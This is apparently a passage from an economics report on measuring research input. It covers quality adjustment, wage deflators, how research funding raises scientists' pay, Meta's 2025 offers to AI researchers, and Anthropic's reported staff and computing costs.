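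A hypothetical laboratory employs 100 junior researchers at $0.5 million each and 20 senior researchers at $2 million each. A few years later, it employs 250 juniors at the same pay and 30 seniors at $4 million each, while the outside wage has risen by 5%.

| Measure | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 120 | 280 | 2.33× |
| Staff valued at base-year pay | $90m | $185m | 2.06× |
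| Staff bill | $90m | $245m | 2.72× |
| Staff bill ÷ outside wage | $90m | $233m | 2.59× |

The difference between 2.33 and 2.06 comes from a fall in average researcher quality, which a headcount doesn't measure. Most of the new staff are juniors, so the average researcher's value at base-year pay falls 12%, from $750,000 to $661,000.

The laboratory employs the same people in both calculations, but 2.72 is higher than 2.06 because it uses the seniors' new pay. Deflating by the outside wage removes only the 5% rise in pay across the economy, leaving growth by a factor of 2.59. That is still 26% more than the quality-adjusted figure of 2.06, because seniors' pay rose much faster than other people's.

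Dividing the staff bill by the laboratory's own average pay instead gives 2.33, the same as the headcount. Average pay rose from $750,000 to $875,000 because raises for seniors outweighed the effect of hiring juniors. Dividing by average pay removes both effects, although only the raises were a change in price.

The Törnqvist formula gives 1.97, slightly less than weighting by base-year pay, because seniors' raises increase their share of total pay and the number of seniors grew more slowly than the number of juniors. A pay rise can't add to this index by itself, but it can change how much each group's growth counts.

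Any fixed weighting of juniors and seniors gives growth between 1.5-fold, the growth in the number of seniors, and 2.5-fold, the growth in the number of juniors. Spending divided by the outside wage grew 2.59-fold, which is above that range. To defend 2.59 as the growth in research input, one would have to argue that individual researchers now contribute more than before, perhaps because seniors became twice as productive when their pay doubled.

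### Whether relative pay matches relative contribution

Base-year weights treat each senior as worth four juniors because seniors earned four times as much that year. The table below shows how the laboratory's growth changes under other assumptions.

| A senior's contribution, in juniors | Growth of research input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33× |
| 2 | 2.21× |
| 4 | 2.06× |
| 8 | 1.88× |
| 30 | 1.64× |

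Differences between individual scientists may be far larger than four to one. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American universities and colleges how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Someone who would give up more salary for the same resources presumably expects to achieve more with them, so Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers to estimate how productive each professor expected to be.

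Bertolotti and colleagues estimated that, within broad fields, professors at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. The ratio fell to about 29 when they compared people in narrower fields and controlled for other differences. They regard both figures as plausible upper bounds because the estimates rest on hypothetical choices and on professors' beliefs about themselves. The estimates correlate with publications, citations and grants, but they can't separate talent from advantages built up over a career, such as a well-equipped laboratory.

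Pay varies much less. In Ekerdt and Wu's data for 2017, the variance of researchers' log earnings was about 0.42. If earnings are log-normally distributed, a researcher at the 90th percentile earned about five times as much as one at the 10th. The two studies cover different people, and surveys often miss the highest earners, but a gap this wide suggests that pay weights understate how much the best researchers contribute.

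Paper counts are also very unequal. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) cites evidence that a very small proportion of scientists produce most published research. It also reports that evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research agency in 2013 had 22 publications on average, almost twice as many as those hired about a decade earlier. Competition for jobs probably explains this better than a doubling of ability, which is a reason to distrust such counts.

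It is less clear that output rises with seniority. On average, professors' output grows quickly, peaks and then slowly declines, but *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that many careers do not follow this curve. A model that allowed the trend to change partway through a career fitted better than a straight line for only a third of the researchers.

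*Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's research falls steadily over a career. Averages hide this decline because better scientists keep publishing for longer. Senior researchers may therefore be better than juniors mainly because weaker researchers have left. If a laboratory's headcount is weighted by seniority to adjust for quality, promoting 50 juniors would raise it immediately, even if their work stayed the same.

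The same problem arises when a laboratory hires new seniors. If the 10 additional seniors in the example were only half as good as the original 20, growth at base-year pay would be 1.94 instead of 2.06. This is Ekerdt and Wu's argument applied within a single job level. An index that gives everyone at that level the same weight can't capture the drop in average ability.

Employers may also pay their best people less than they contribute. Bils, Kaymak and Wu argue in *Robinson Meets Roy* that an employer can pay workers further below their contribution when they are especially well suited to that employer, because they would lose more by leaving. Brazilian administrative data fit this prediction, and the effect is larger for high-wage workers within each firm.

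If this had happened in the example, seniors might have been worth eight juniors all along, and the doubling of their pay would have brought it into line with what they already contributed. The later pay ratio would then be the better weight for both years, and research input would have grown 1.88-fold.

Deferred pay has the opposite effect. An employer may underpay people early in their careers and overpay them later to encourage them to stay. If seniors earned four times as much as juniors but contributed only twice as much, growth would be 2.21. Share awards can have the same effect when part of this year's pay rewards work from earlier years.

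Annual pay also doesn't measure hours worked. If everyone at the laboratory went from a 50-hour week to a 60-hour week without a raise, headcount and the staff bill would stay the same, but total hours would be 20% higher, and growth at base-year pay would rise from 2.06 to 2.47. Longer hours also complicate studies of pay. To make hourly earnings comparable, Ekerdt and Wu left out anyone who worked 48 hours a week or more, which probably removed some of the most committed researchers.

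### What data an AI laboratory would need

A company's total headcount and total pay are not enough to separate quality from price. In the example, staff numbers rose from 120 to 280 and the staff bill from $90 million to $245 million. The laboratory ended up with 250 juniors and 30 better-paid seniors, and its research input at base-year pay grew 2.06-fold. The same totals would fit a laboratory that ended up with 210 juniors and 70 seniors, all on their original pay. In that case, research input would have grown 2.72-fold with no price increase.

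Telling these cases apart requires the number of staff at each level in both years and their pay in at least one of those years. Job levels also need to be defined consistently, since a company that gives out senior titles more freely would appear to have improved its staff. Data on hours and previous experience would help check whether people at the same level were comparable.

The national statistics above are a poor substitute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' detailed series from 2023 covers manufacturing and air transport, so it includes chip factories but not AI software companies. Its groups are also too broad to separate a leading AI researcher from an ordinary engineer of the same age, sex and education.

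Ekerdt and Wu's estimate does not apply directly to AI companies, because it describes a whole country's research workforce over six decades, and nearly all of the decline in average ability comes from the growth of college education. A single laboratory can expand by recruiting experienced researchers from universities and competitors. If it becomes a more attractive place to work, its new recruits could be better than its existing staff.

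## US federal research funding: when more money raises scientists' pay

A whole field can't grow the way a single laboratory can, by hiring from its competitors. When every employer in a field has more money, they bid against each other for many of the same people, and part of the money ends up as higher pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, points out that spending on researchers could double without producing any more research if their wages doubled too. Economists have looked for this effect in US federal research funding and in other countries' subsidies and tax credits.

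### Pay among defence scientists

During the Cold War, the US government paid for a large share of American research, much of it for the Pentagon. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) studied how this money affected the wages of scientific workers from 1968 to 1994. He used wage data from the Current Population Survey, which Bloom and colleagues also used for their graduate incomes.

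Goolsbee argues that most research spending goes to salaries and that the supply of researchers is inelastic, meaning their number responds little to pay. Extra federal money should therefore raise pay. The data showed that it did, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This contrast is strong evidence that federal money caused the pay rises, because a general boom in demand for engineers should have raised chemical engineers' pay too.

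Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such policies produce may be 30% to 50% too high. If the usual method estimates that a funding increase produced 10% more research, the true figure would be between 6.7% and 7.7%. Pay also rose at employers that received no federal money. Computer manufacturers, for example, had to pay their electrical engineers more, so they could afford less research.

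### How a rise in the staff bill divides

The elasticity of supply, e, is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when their pay rises by 1%. If e is constant and pay elsewhere doesn't change, headcount L depends on pay w as follows, where c is a constant:

L = c × w^e

Multiplying both sides by w gives the staff bill:

wL = c × w^(1+e)

If the staff bill grows by a factor of B, pay therefore grows by a factor of B^(1/(1+e)) and headcount by B^(e/(1+e)). Of the staff bill's growth rate, a fraction e/(1+e) comes from extra people and 1/(1+e) from higher pay.

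If e is 0.5 and the staff bill triples, a third of the growth, in log terms, comes from extra people. Headcount therefore rises by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, and pay rises by a factor of 3^(2/3), or 2.08. The table shows the split for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of supply | Headcount | Pay | Staff bill ÷ outside wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 3.00× | 3× |
| 0.2 | 1.20× | 2.50× | 3× |
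| 0.5 | 1.44× | 2.08× | 3× |
| 1 | 1.73× | 1.73× | 3× |
| 2 | 2.08× | 1.44× | 3× |
| 5 | 2.50× | 1.20× | 3× |

Dividing the staff bill by an outside wage makes research input triple in every row, even when nobody new has joined the field. Dividing by researchers' own pay instead gives the figures in the headcount column. If existing researchers respond to higher pay by working longer hours, research increases by somewhat more than headcount does.

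### One employer, the federal government and the whole field

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, and the elasticity of supply to the field is 0.5. The federal government pays 400 of them, or 40%, which is close to its 40.5% share of all US research spending in 1990 (Freeman and Van Reenen 2009, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*). The table shows what happens when different employers spend 10% more on staff while everyone else's staff budget stays the same.

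| Who spends 10% more | Change in pay | Its own researchers | Everyone else's researchers | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 20 researchers | +0.1% | 20 → 22 | 980 → 979 | 1,000 → 1,001 |
| The federal government | +2.6% | 400 → 429 | 600 → 585 | 1,000 → 1,013 |
| Every employer | +6.6% | 1,000 → 1,032 | – | 1,000 → 1,032 |

The company gets almost 10% more researchers for its money and hardly affects pay. The supply it faces has an elasticity of about 70, compared with 0.5 for the field, because it can recruit from rivals. (Real employers face a much less elastic supply, since few people change jobs for a 0.1% raise.) But about two-thirds of its extra researchers come from those rivals. Romer likewise argues that a subsidy such as a grant may well let one company hire more scientists, but employment can't rise at every company if the total number of scientists is fixed.

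The federal row also helps reconcile two descriptions of Goolsbee's result. According to Forbes ASAP, most of the federal money went into higher salaries, but an overestimate of 30% to 50% seems to imply that only a quarter to a third of it did. In the example, federal spending grows by 10% and the number of federally funded researchers by 7.2%, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in federally funded research by about 40%. Yet the field as a whole gains only 13 researchers, who would have cost $1.3 million at the old pay. The other $2.7 million of the extra $4 million goes into higher pay across the field. The example assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which is not Goolsbee's estimate, but it shows that the two descriptions can be compatible.

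### Why supply responds slowly

In the first year of a funding boom, a field can recruit mostly people who already have the right training. Over ten years, students can choose the subject because it pays well and then qualify in it. According to Romer, a doctorate takes four to eight years after a four-year undergraduate degree. A bidding war that lasts only months, like the one among AI companies in 2025, ends before any new student could qualify.

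Suppose the elasticity is 0.2 after one year and 2 after ten, and the staff bill triples and stays there. After one year, headcount is 1.20 times its original level and pay is 2.50 times its original level. After ten years, headcount has risen to 2.08 times its original level and pay has fallen back to 1.44 times. Spending divided by the outside wage does not grow between these dates, although the number of researchers rises by 73%. Deflating by an outside wage can therefore overstate the growth of research early in a boom and understate it later.

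Students also need to know what scientists earn. Romer had an assistant begin applications to the top ten American graduate departments in each of six scientific and engineering fields. None of the 60 departments provided the distribution of their graduates' salaries, even after a follow-up request. Seven of the top ten business schools and four of the top ten law schools included salary information in their first reply. Students may learn about pay in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that supply is inelastic.

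When more funding raises scientists' pay, large increases in research look harder to achieve. Romer calculated that spending another 1% of US GDP on research, then about $100 billion a year, would require roughly 500,000 more research workers if each cost $200,000 to hire and equip. The workforce probably can't grow by that many people in a year, even though a budget can grow by $100 billion.

People who train as scientists in response to a funding boom may qualify after it has ended. Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, then let it grow much more slowly. Someone who began a six-year doctorate in 2002 would have finished in 2008, when the budget's purchasing power was 11% below its 2003 peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH)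 Funding* (2026). Freeman and Van Reenen found that the surge and slowdown caused substantial adjustment problems for researchers. They also note that scientists submit more proposals when an agency offers more and larger grants, but in the short run may also submit more when it cuts the number of awards. After such a cut, the same number of scientists may spend more of their time applying for money.

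### Tests on subsidies and tax credits

If part of a subsidy goes into pay, research spending should rise faster than research employment. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, tested this across a panel of OECD countries, using a method that tried to account for research growth affecting subsidies as well as the reverse. They found that subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20% more than research employment, so a subsidy that raised employment by 5% would raise spending by about 6%.

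An earlier version of *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* put the gap at 20% to 30%. It also found that raising the direct subsidy rate by one percentage point increased business research employment by at least 1% in the long run, so subsidies did increase the amount of research.

Wolff and Reinthaler inferred the pay rise from the gap between spending and employment. But spending per researcher can also rise because laboratories buy more equipment. They are therefore more cautious in the 2008 article than in the earlier version, concluding only that subsidies "may" raise wages under standard assumptions about production.

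Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, examined pay itself, using data on Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004. The Dutch government gives companies a tax credit for part of their researchers' wages. Lokshin and Mohnen found that a 10% increase in the fraction of the wage that the credit covered raised pay by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run.

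If a shortage of researchers were the only cause, the effect on pay should shrink as more people train, but the long-run estimate is slightly larger than the short-run one. The paper's model allows staff to share in an employer's gains, so the credit may have raised pay partly through bargaining. Bargaining would raise spending per researcher, as a shortage does.

Other evidence suggests that public funding increases private research. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of industries in OECD countries and companies in France. Governments may favour industries that are already expanding, so the study used predicted changes in defence research funding to isolate the effect of public money. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research, and data on wages and employment suggested that companies had hired more researchers, not just raised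 pay.

This conflicts with Goolsbee's conclusion that federal spending crowds out private research. Comparing industries or companies with each other could explain part of the difference, because an industry that receives more money can take researchers from one that receives less, and such comparisons can miss a pay rise that affects every industry. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the supply of researchers is nearly fixed in every field.

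Average pay could also have risen because laboratories used the money to hire better researchers. This objection is strongest against the Dutch result, because a company with a larger credit could hire better researchers away from one with a smaller credit. The average pay at the company with the larger credit would then rise even if it paid no more for researchers of the same ability.

The objection is weaker against Goolsbee's study, which covers whole occupations, because a good physicist who moves from a company to a defence laboratory doesn't change the average ability of physicists. New entrants could change it, but Ekerdt and Wu's evidence suggests that people on the margin of research are less able than the average researcher. If so, a boom lowers average ability, and the rise in average pay understates the rise in pay for a researcher of a given ability.

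### A price index for biomedical research

The NIH has its own deflator, the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis updates each year under an agreement with the NIH. The index tracks the prices of biomedical research inputs, including staff, supplies and equipment. Its growth indicates how much the NIH budget must rise to keep its purchasing power. The index has historically grown faster than the GDP price index, so deflating by general inflation would overstate the growth of biomedical research.

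A simple index of this type weights the growth of each price by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on researchers and $40 million on everything else, and the researchers' pay then doubles. The index rises by half and so does total spending, from $80 million to $120 million, so measured research input doesn't change. Dividing spending by researchers' pay alone would show a 25% fall.

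The Congressional Research Service gives the NIH budget both in current dollars and in 2024 dollars, using the June 2025 update of the index. Dividing one by the other gives the index values in the table.

| Fiscal year | Budget, current dollars | Budget, 2024 dollars | Index (2024 = 100) | Rise in index over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7bn | $29.9bn | 45.7 | 3.4% |
| 2003 | $27.2bn | $50.2bn | 54.1 | 3.5% |
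| 2015 | $30.3bn | $39.0bn | 77.7 | 2.0% |
| 2022 | $45.2bn | $48.6bn | 93.0 | 4.6% |
| 2023 | $47.7bn | $49.4bn | 96.6 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | $47.3bn | $47.3bn | 100.0 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | $47.0bn | $45.8bn | 102.6 | 2.6% |
| 2026 | $47.5bn | $45.1bn | 105.4 | 2.7% |

The values for 2025 and 2026 rely on projections. The budget figures also leave out most emergency funding, including more than $10 billion in 2009, equal to about a third of that year's regular budget.

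Between 1998 and 2003, the budget grew by a factor of 1.99 in current dollars but only 1.68 after adjustment for research prices. By 2026 it was 75% larger than in 2003 in current dollars but bought 10.3% less.

The doubling seems to have had little effect on the index, which rose by 3.4% a year from 1998 to 2003, compared with 3.1% a year in both the two years before and the twelve years after. This is a smaller effect than Goolsbee's results might suggest, although a fuller test would also allow for changes in general inflation. The supply of people may have been more elastic in biomedical research than in defence research. Freeman and Van Reenen note that many American universities recruit postdoctoral researchers and professors from abroad, while defence laboratories and contractors hire only US citizens for critical research.

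Even a good index for one field can't show where a funder's extra researchers came from. If the NIH pays for 1,000 more scientists and 600 of them came from drug companies, its deflated budget reflects all 1,000, but the field has gained only 400.

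## Meta's 2025 offers and what very high pay measures

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It was setting up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nearly everyone it wanted to hire was already working on AI, so the offers could greatly increase research spending with almost no increase in the number of AI researchers.

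### What Meta offered, and to whom

The most famous figure came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast on June 17, 2025, that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and more than that in yearly pay (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses*, 2025). An offer of that size would total more than $500 million over four years. Altman added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. He was not a neutral source, since he was trying to keep those people.

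Meta disputed his account. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) quotes from a leaked staff meeting at which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, implied that only a few people in very senior roles might have received offers of that size. He said the terms were "all these different things", not a sign-on bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta with two colleagues from OpenAI's Zurich office, said it was "fake news" that they had each received a $100 million sign-on bonus, but he didn't say what Meta would pay him in total. Bosworth's version is plausible, because $100 million over four years is $25 million a year, only slightly more than most of Meta's top officers already earned.

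The evidence is better for the package that Matt Deitke accepted. Deitke, then 24, had recently co-founded the startup Vercept. Meta first offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to a New York Times story that ran in The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). He turned it down to stay at Vercept. Zuckerberg then met him, and Meta raised the offer to as much as $250 million, with up to $100 million in the first year. Deitke joined in July. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* notes, however, that the Times relied on two sources for its account of the negotiations.

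The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Meta's package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, given top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called this "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising. Tulloch refused, so Meta spent nothing on the offer.

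| Offer | Reported total | Average per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deitke, first offer | About $125m over four years | $31m | Declined |
| Deitke, second offer | Up to $250m over four years | Up to $62.5m | Accepted |
| Tulloch | Up to $1.5bn over at least six years | Up to $250m | Refused, but he joined later on undisclosed terms |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | More than $200m over several years | Tens of millions | Accepted, but he left after about seven months |
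| Others with experience of building generative AI | $8m over four years to $20m a year | $2m to $20m | Varied |

The last row, from Newcomer, probably describes more people than the rest of the table. Meta's ordinary research scientists earned much less, with median pay of around $400,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025).

Even a reliable total doesn't show how much Meta spent in a given year. If Deitke received $100 million in his first year, the other three years would average $50 million. Dividing each year's payments by an outside wage would then make his research input appear to fall by half, on average, after the first year.

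Another problem is that the packages were often heavily weighted towards stock, as Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) points out, and could lose much of their value if Meta's share price fell. Suppose a researcher receives $10 million in cash and shares worth $40 million when the company awards them. If the share price halves before the researcher can sell, the package is worth $30 million, and if the price doubles, $90 million, even though the researcher does the same work in both cases.

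### Counter-offers and departures

By early August 2025, Meta had approached more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to Jin and Hagey. It had also hired at least two from Anthropic. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI responded by improving its own pay. jrwan's news digest *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250M Pay Packages* mentions one-time bonuses of millions of dollars for selected researchers and engineers shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. Such bonuses raise spending on staff even when nobody changes jobs.

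Meta paused most hiring for the new group later that month, according to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). TBD Lab, the team at the centre of the effort, had about 50 members by September. One recruit, Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month.

More of the well-known recruits left in 2026. Jiahui Yu, one of 11 key recruits Zuckerberg had named in July 2025, left in August 2026 to start a company, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). OpenAI hired Pang away after pursuing him for months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. If Meta had spread $200 million evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in his seven months there. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* notes that the package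 reportedly depended on milestones, so he may have received less. Adding up announced packages would therefore overstate what Meta paid.

Tulloch joined Meta after all in late 2025, but stayed for less than a year. Albergotti reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant. He then went to Anthropic to work on making models cheaper to train and run, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had recruited from the data company Scale AI, was still running its AI effort in August 2026.

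It is unclear whether top researchers' pay kept rising in 2026. Laboratories were still hiring the same people from each other, which is consistent with pay that was still rising or had plateaued at a very high level. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Meta had introduced a new stock-option programme for six senior executives, but executives' options are weak evidence of researchers' pay.

### Adding 40 very highly paid researchers to a laboratory of 1,000

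Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and then hires 40 more at $50 million each, while the outside wage stays at $100,000.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1.04× |
| Staff bill | $1bn | $3bn | 3× |
| Mean pay | $1m | $2.9m | 2.9× |
| Median pay | $1m | $1m | 1× |
| Staff bill ÷ outside wage | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3× |
| Staff bill ÷ mean own pay | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1.04× |
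| Staff bill ÷ median own pay | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3× |

Dividing spending by mean pay gives headcount by definition. Dividing it by median pay gives the same growth as dividing by the outside wage, because the typical researcher's pay hasn't changed. An analyst who uses the laboratory's own pay as a deflator could therefore report that research grew by 4% if the company publishes mean pay, or that it tripled if the company publishes median pay.

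Forty people is a realistic number for a group like TBD Lab, but $50 million each is near the top of the reported range. At $10 million each, the staff bill would grow by only 40%.

Research input would have tripled only if each recruit contributed as much as 50 existing researchers. This is possible, since Bertolotti and colleagues' upper estimate of the gap between strong and weak professors was about that large, but here the comparison is with an average colleague.

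A quality-adjusted headcount would value the recruits at what similar people earned before the bidding began. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, writes in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that many people who trained AI models already earned $5 million to $10 million a year. At those rates, the 40 recruits would have cost $200 million to $400 million, so research input would have grown by 20% to 40%. The remaining $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion of the new pay would be a price increase.

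Median pay is a better deflator when everyone gets a raise. Suppose the laboratory also gives its original 1,000 researchers 50% more to stop them leaving. The staff bill rises to $3.5 billion and the median to $1.5 million. Spending on staff is then 3.5 times its original level when divided by the outside wage, but 2.3 times when divided by the median. Dividing by the median removes the effect of the general raise but not the extra pay of the 40 recruits.

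The results change again if research spending includes computing power. Suppose the laboratory spends $9 billion on computing both before and after it hires the 40 recruits, and gives nobody a raise. Total spending rises from $10 billion to $12 billion, so research input rises by 20% if the deflator is either the outside wage or the median. If the deflator is mean pay, research input falls by 58%, from 10,000 to 4,160, even though the laboratory has the same computers and 40 more people.

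### Larger computing budgets and scarce ability

The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars* gives two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. The first is that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding one. The second is that a performer can reach a much larger audience at little extra cost, for example through recordings. If a slightly better singer can charge 10% more per listener and also attracts 50% more listeners, that singer earns 65% more.

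In AI research, the computing budget can take the place of the audience. If a researcher's decisions raise the value a laboratory gets from its computing budget, C, by a fraction q, the researcher is worth q × C to the laboratory. If one candidate has a q of 2% and the next best has 1.5%, the better candidate is worth an extra $5 million a year with a $1 billion budget and $50 million with a $10 billion budget. The gap in pay could therefore grow tenfold without any change in either person's ability.

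Zuckerberg gave a similar explanation in an interview described in TechRepublic's *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers. Ng made the same argument, noting that Meta planned capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025. Forty researchers at $50 million each would cost about 3% of that. Meta could therefore afford the offers and might profit from them, but this doesn't show that its recruits were much better than the people it could have hired for less.

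If the recruits are better, Meta gets more research input, and a quality-adjusted headcount should include it. But a raise that comes only from a larger computing budget doesn't represent more labour, just as a new railway station raises the rent of nearby land without adding any land. Total research spending already counts the extra computers. Counting the raise as additional research too would treat a higher price as a larger quantity.

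The whole field can still benefit if the best researchers move to the laboratories with the most computing power. Suppose the better candidate works at a laboratory with a $1 billion budget and the other at one with $10 billion. Together they add $170 million of value, but they would add $215 million if they swapped jobs. The same people and computers would then produce more, so the gain is in research productivity, not research input.

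### Bidding for the same people

Deitke's negotiation is strong evidence that competition for a fixed group of researchers also affects pay. Meta's offer doubled between conversations, while Deitke's ability and the length of the contract stayed the same. Dividing the offer by an outside wage would therefore double the measured amount of research Meta proposed to buy from him.

Tulloch's pay history suggests a much larger price increase. Jin and Hagey quote a 2016 email in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. The maximum value of Meta's disputed 2025 offer was more than 300 times that per year. Tulloch had gained nine years of experience, but it's hard to believe he could do 300 times as much research.

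This explanation is compatible with Rosen's. A laboratory's computing budget limits how much it can profitably pay a researcher, and competition determines how much of that the researcher receives. A laboratory that outbids a rival gains one researcher, but the extra money it pays to win does not add to its research input.

A researcher's move between laboratories doesn't change the number of researchers in the field. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta in August 2026, seven months after returning to OpenAI. Meta was his third leading laboratory in eight months, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. If each employer paid him more than the last, the field's wage-deflated spending would have risen with each move.

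### Rivals' methods and rivals' staff

Ng suggests that a company hiring a key employee may also gain insight into a competitor's technology. Trapit Bansal, for example, helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and joined Meta when it had no competitive reasoning model of its own. His knowledge could have saved Meta months of experiments. That knowledge is a useful input for Meta, although much of its value may be gone once colleagues have learned the method. The hire gives the field no new idea, but it may reduce wasted effort if Meta no longer has to rediscover what OpenAI already knows.

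This can't explain every package. Deitke came from a small startup and, before that, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, so he was unlikely to know OpenAI's or Google's secrets.

A company might also hire people to weaken a competitor. After Murati refused to sell Thinking Machines Lab, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, in what Jin and Hagey call a "full-scale raid". This is weak evidence that he wanted to harm a rival, since he had just tried to buy the company and could have wanted the team for its own sake. If part of a pay package pays for weakening the rival, that part buys no research for the employer or the field. The field would do less research if the recruits' new work were less useful than their old work.

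Some of the money may pay for a researcher's ability to attract other recruits. A former head of North American recruitment at Google DeepMind told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that a famous hire can have this effect. If a $50 million researcher brings in five colleagues who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the employer gains six people, but only those who would not otherwise have worked on AI add to the field's headcount.

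### Replacing a founder's shares

Founders who take a job at Meta may have to give up shares in their own companies. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for equity that recruits lost by leaving. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab had been in talks in late 2025 to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, which would have made a 2% stake worth $1 billion on paper. Tulloch's stake is not public, and the talks came after Meta's offer, but even a very large package might have left him no better off.

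Money that replaces lost shares buys no additional research for the employer or the field. It can still sharply increase measured research, because founders' shares usually cost a startup almost nothing when it issues them, and their later rise in value doesn't count as research spending. If a founder on a salary of $500,000 moves to a large laboratory for $50 million a year, mostly to replace a stake, the field's recorded spending on that person rises 100-fold, even if the founder does the same research.

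Wang's move to Meta shows that companies can record similar payments differently. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale distributed the money to its shareholders. Bort and Temkin estimate that Wang's share was probably more than $100 million. That money counted as an investment rather than pay because Meta was buying part of a company. If Meta had hired Wang alone and compensated him for his shares through his contract, the same sum would have appeared in its staff costs.

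## Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts: staff, pay and compute

How companies record pay matters more now that their accounts are a main source of data on AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026. US law requires this document before a company sells shares to the public. An amendment in November added third-quarter results. The shares began trading on November 19, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026).

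### Staff and computing costs since 2024

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Headcount grew 5.6-fold in those 21 months, or 2.7-fold a year. At a steady growth rate, the company would have had about 1,970 employees in September 2025. That is close to the roughly 2,000 implied by the $1.4 million of revenue per employee that Anthropic reported for the year to that date.

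Personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, 486% more than a year earlier, which implies about $538 million in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the staff bill for the third quarter of 2026 at $1.7 billion.

Computing costs much more. Compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 and $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports that the third-quarter figure was 382% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $2.05 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.33 billion for the first half of that year.

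Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about two-thirds of that was for staff and computing, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The calculations below leave out the other third.

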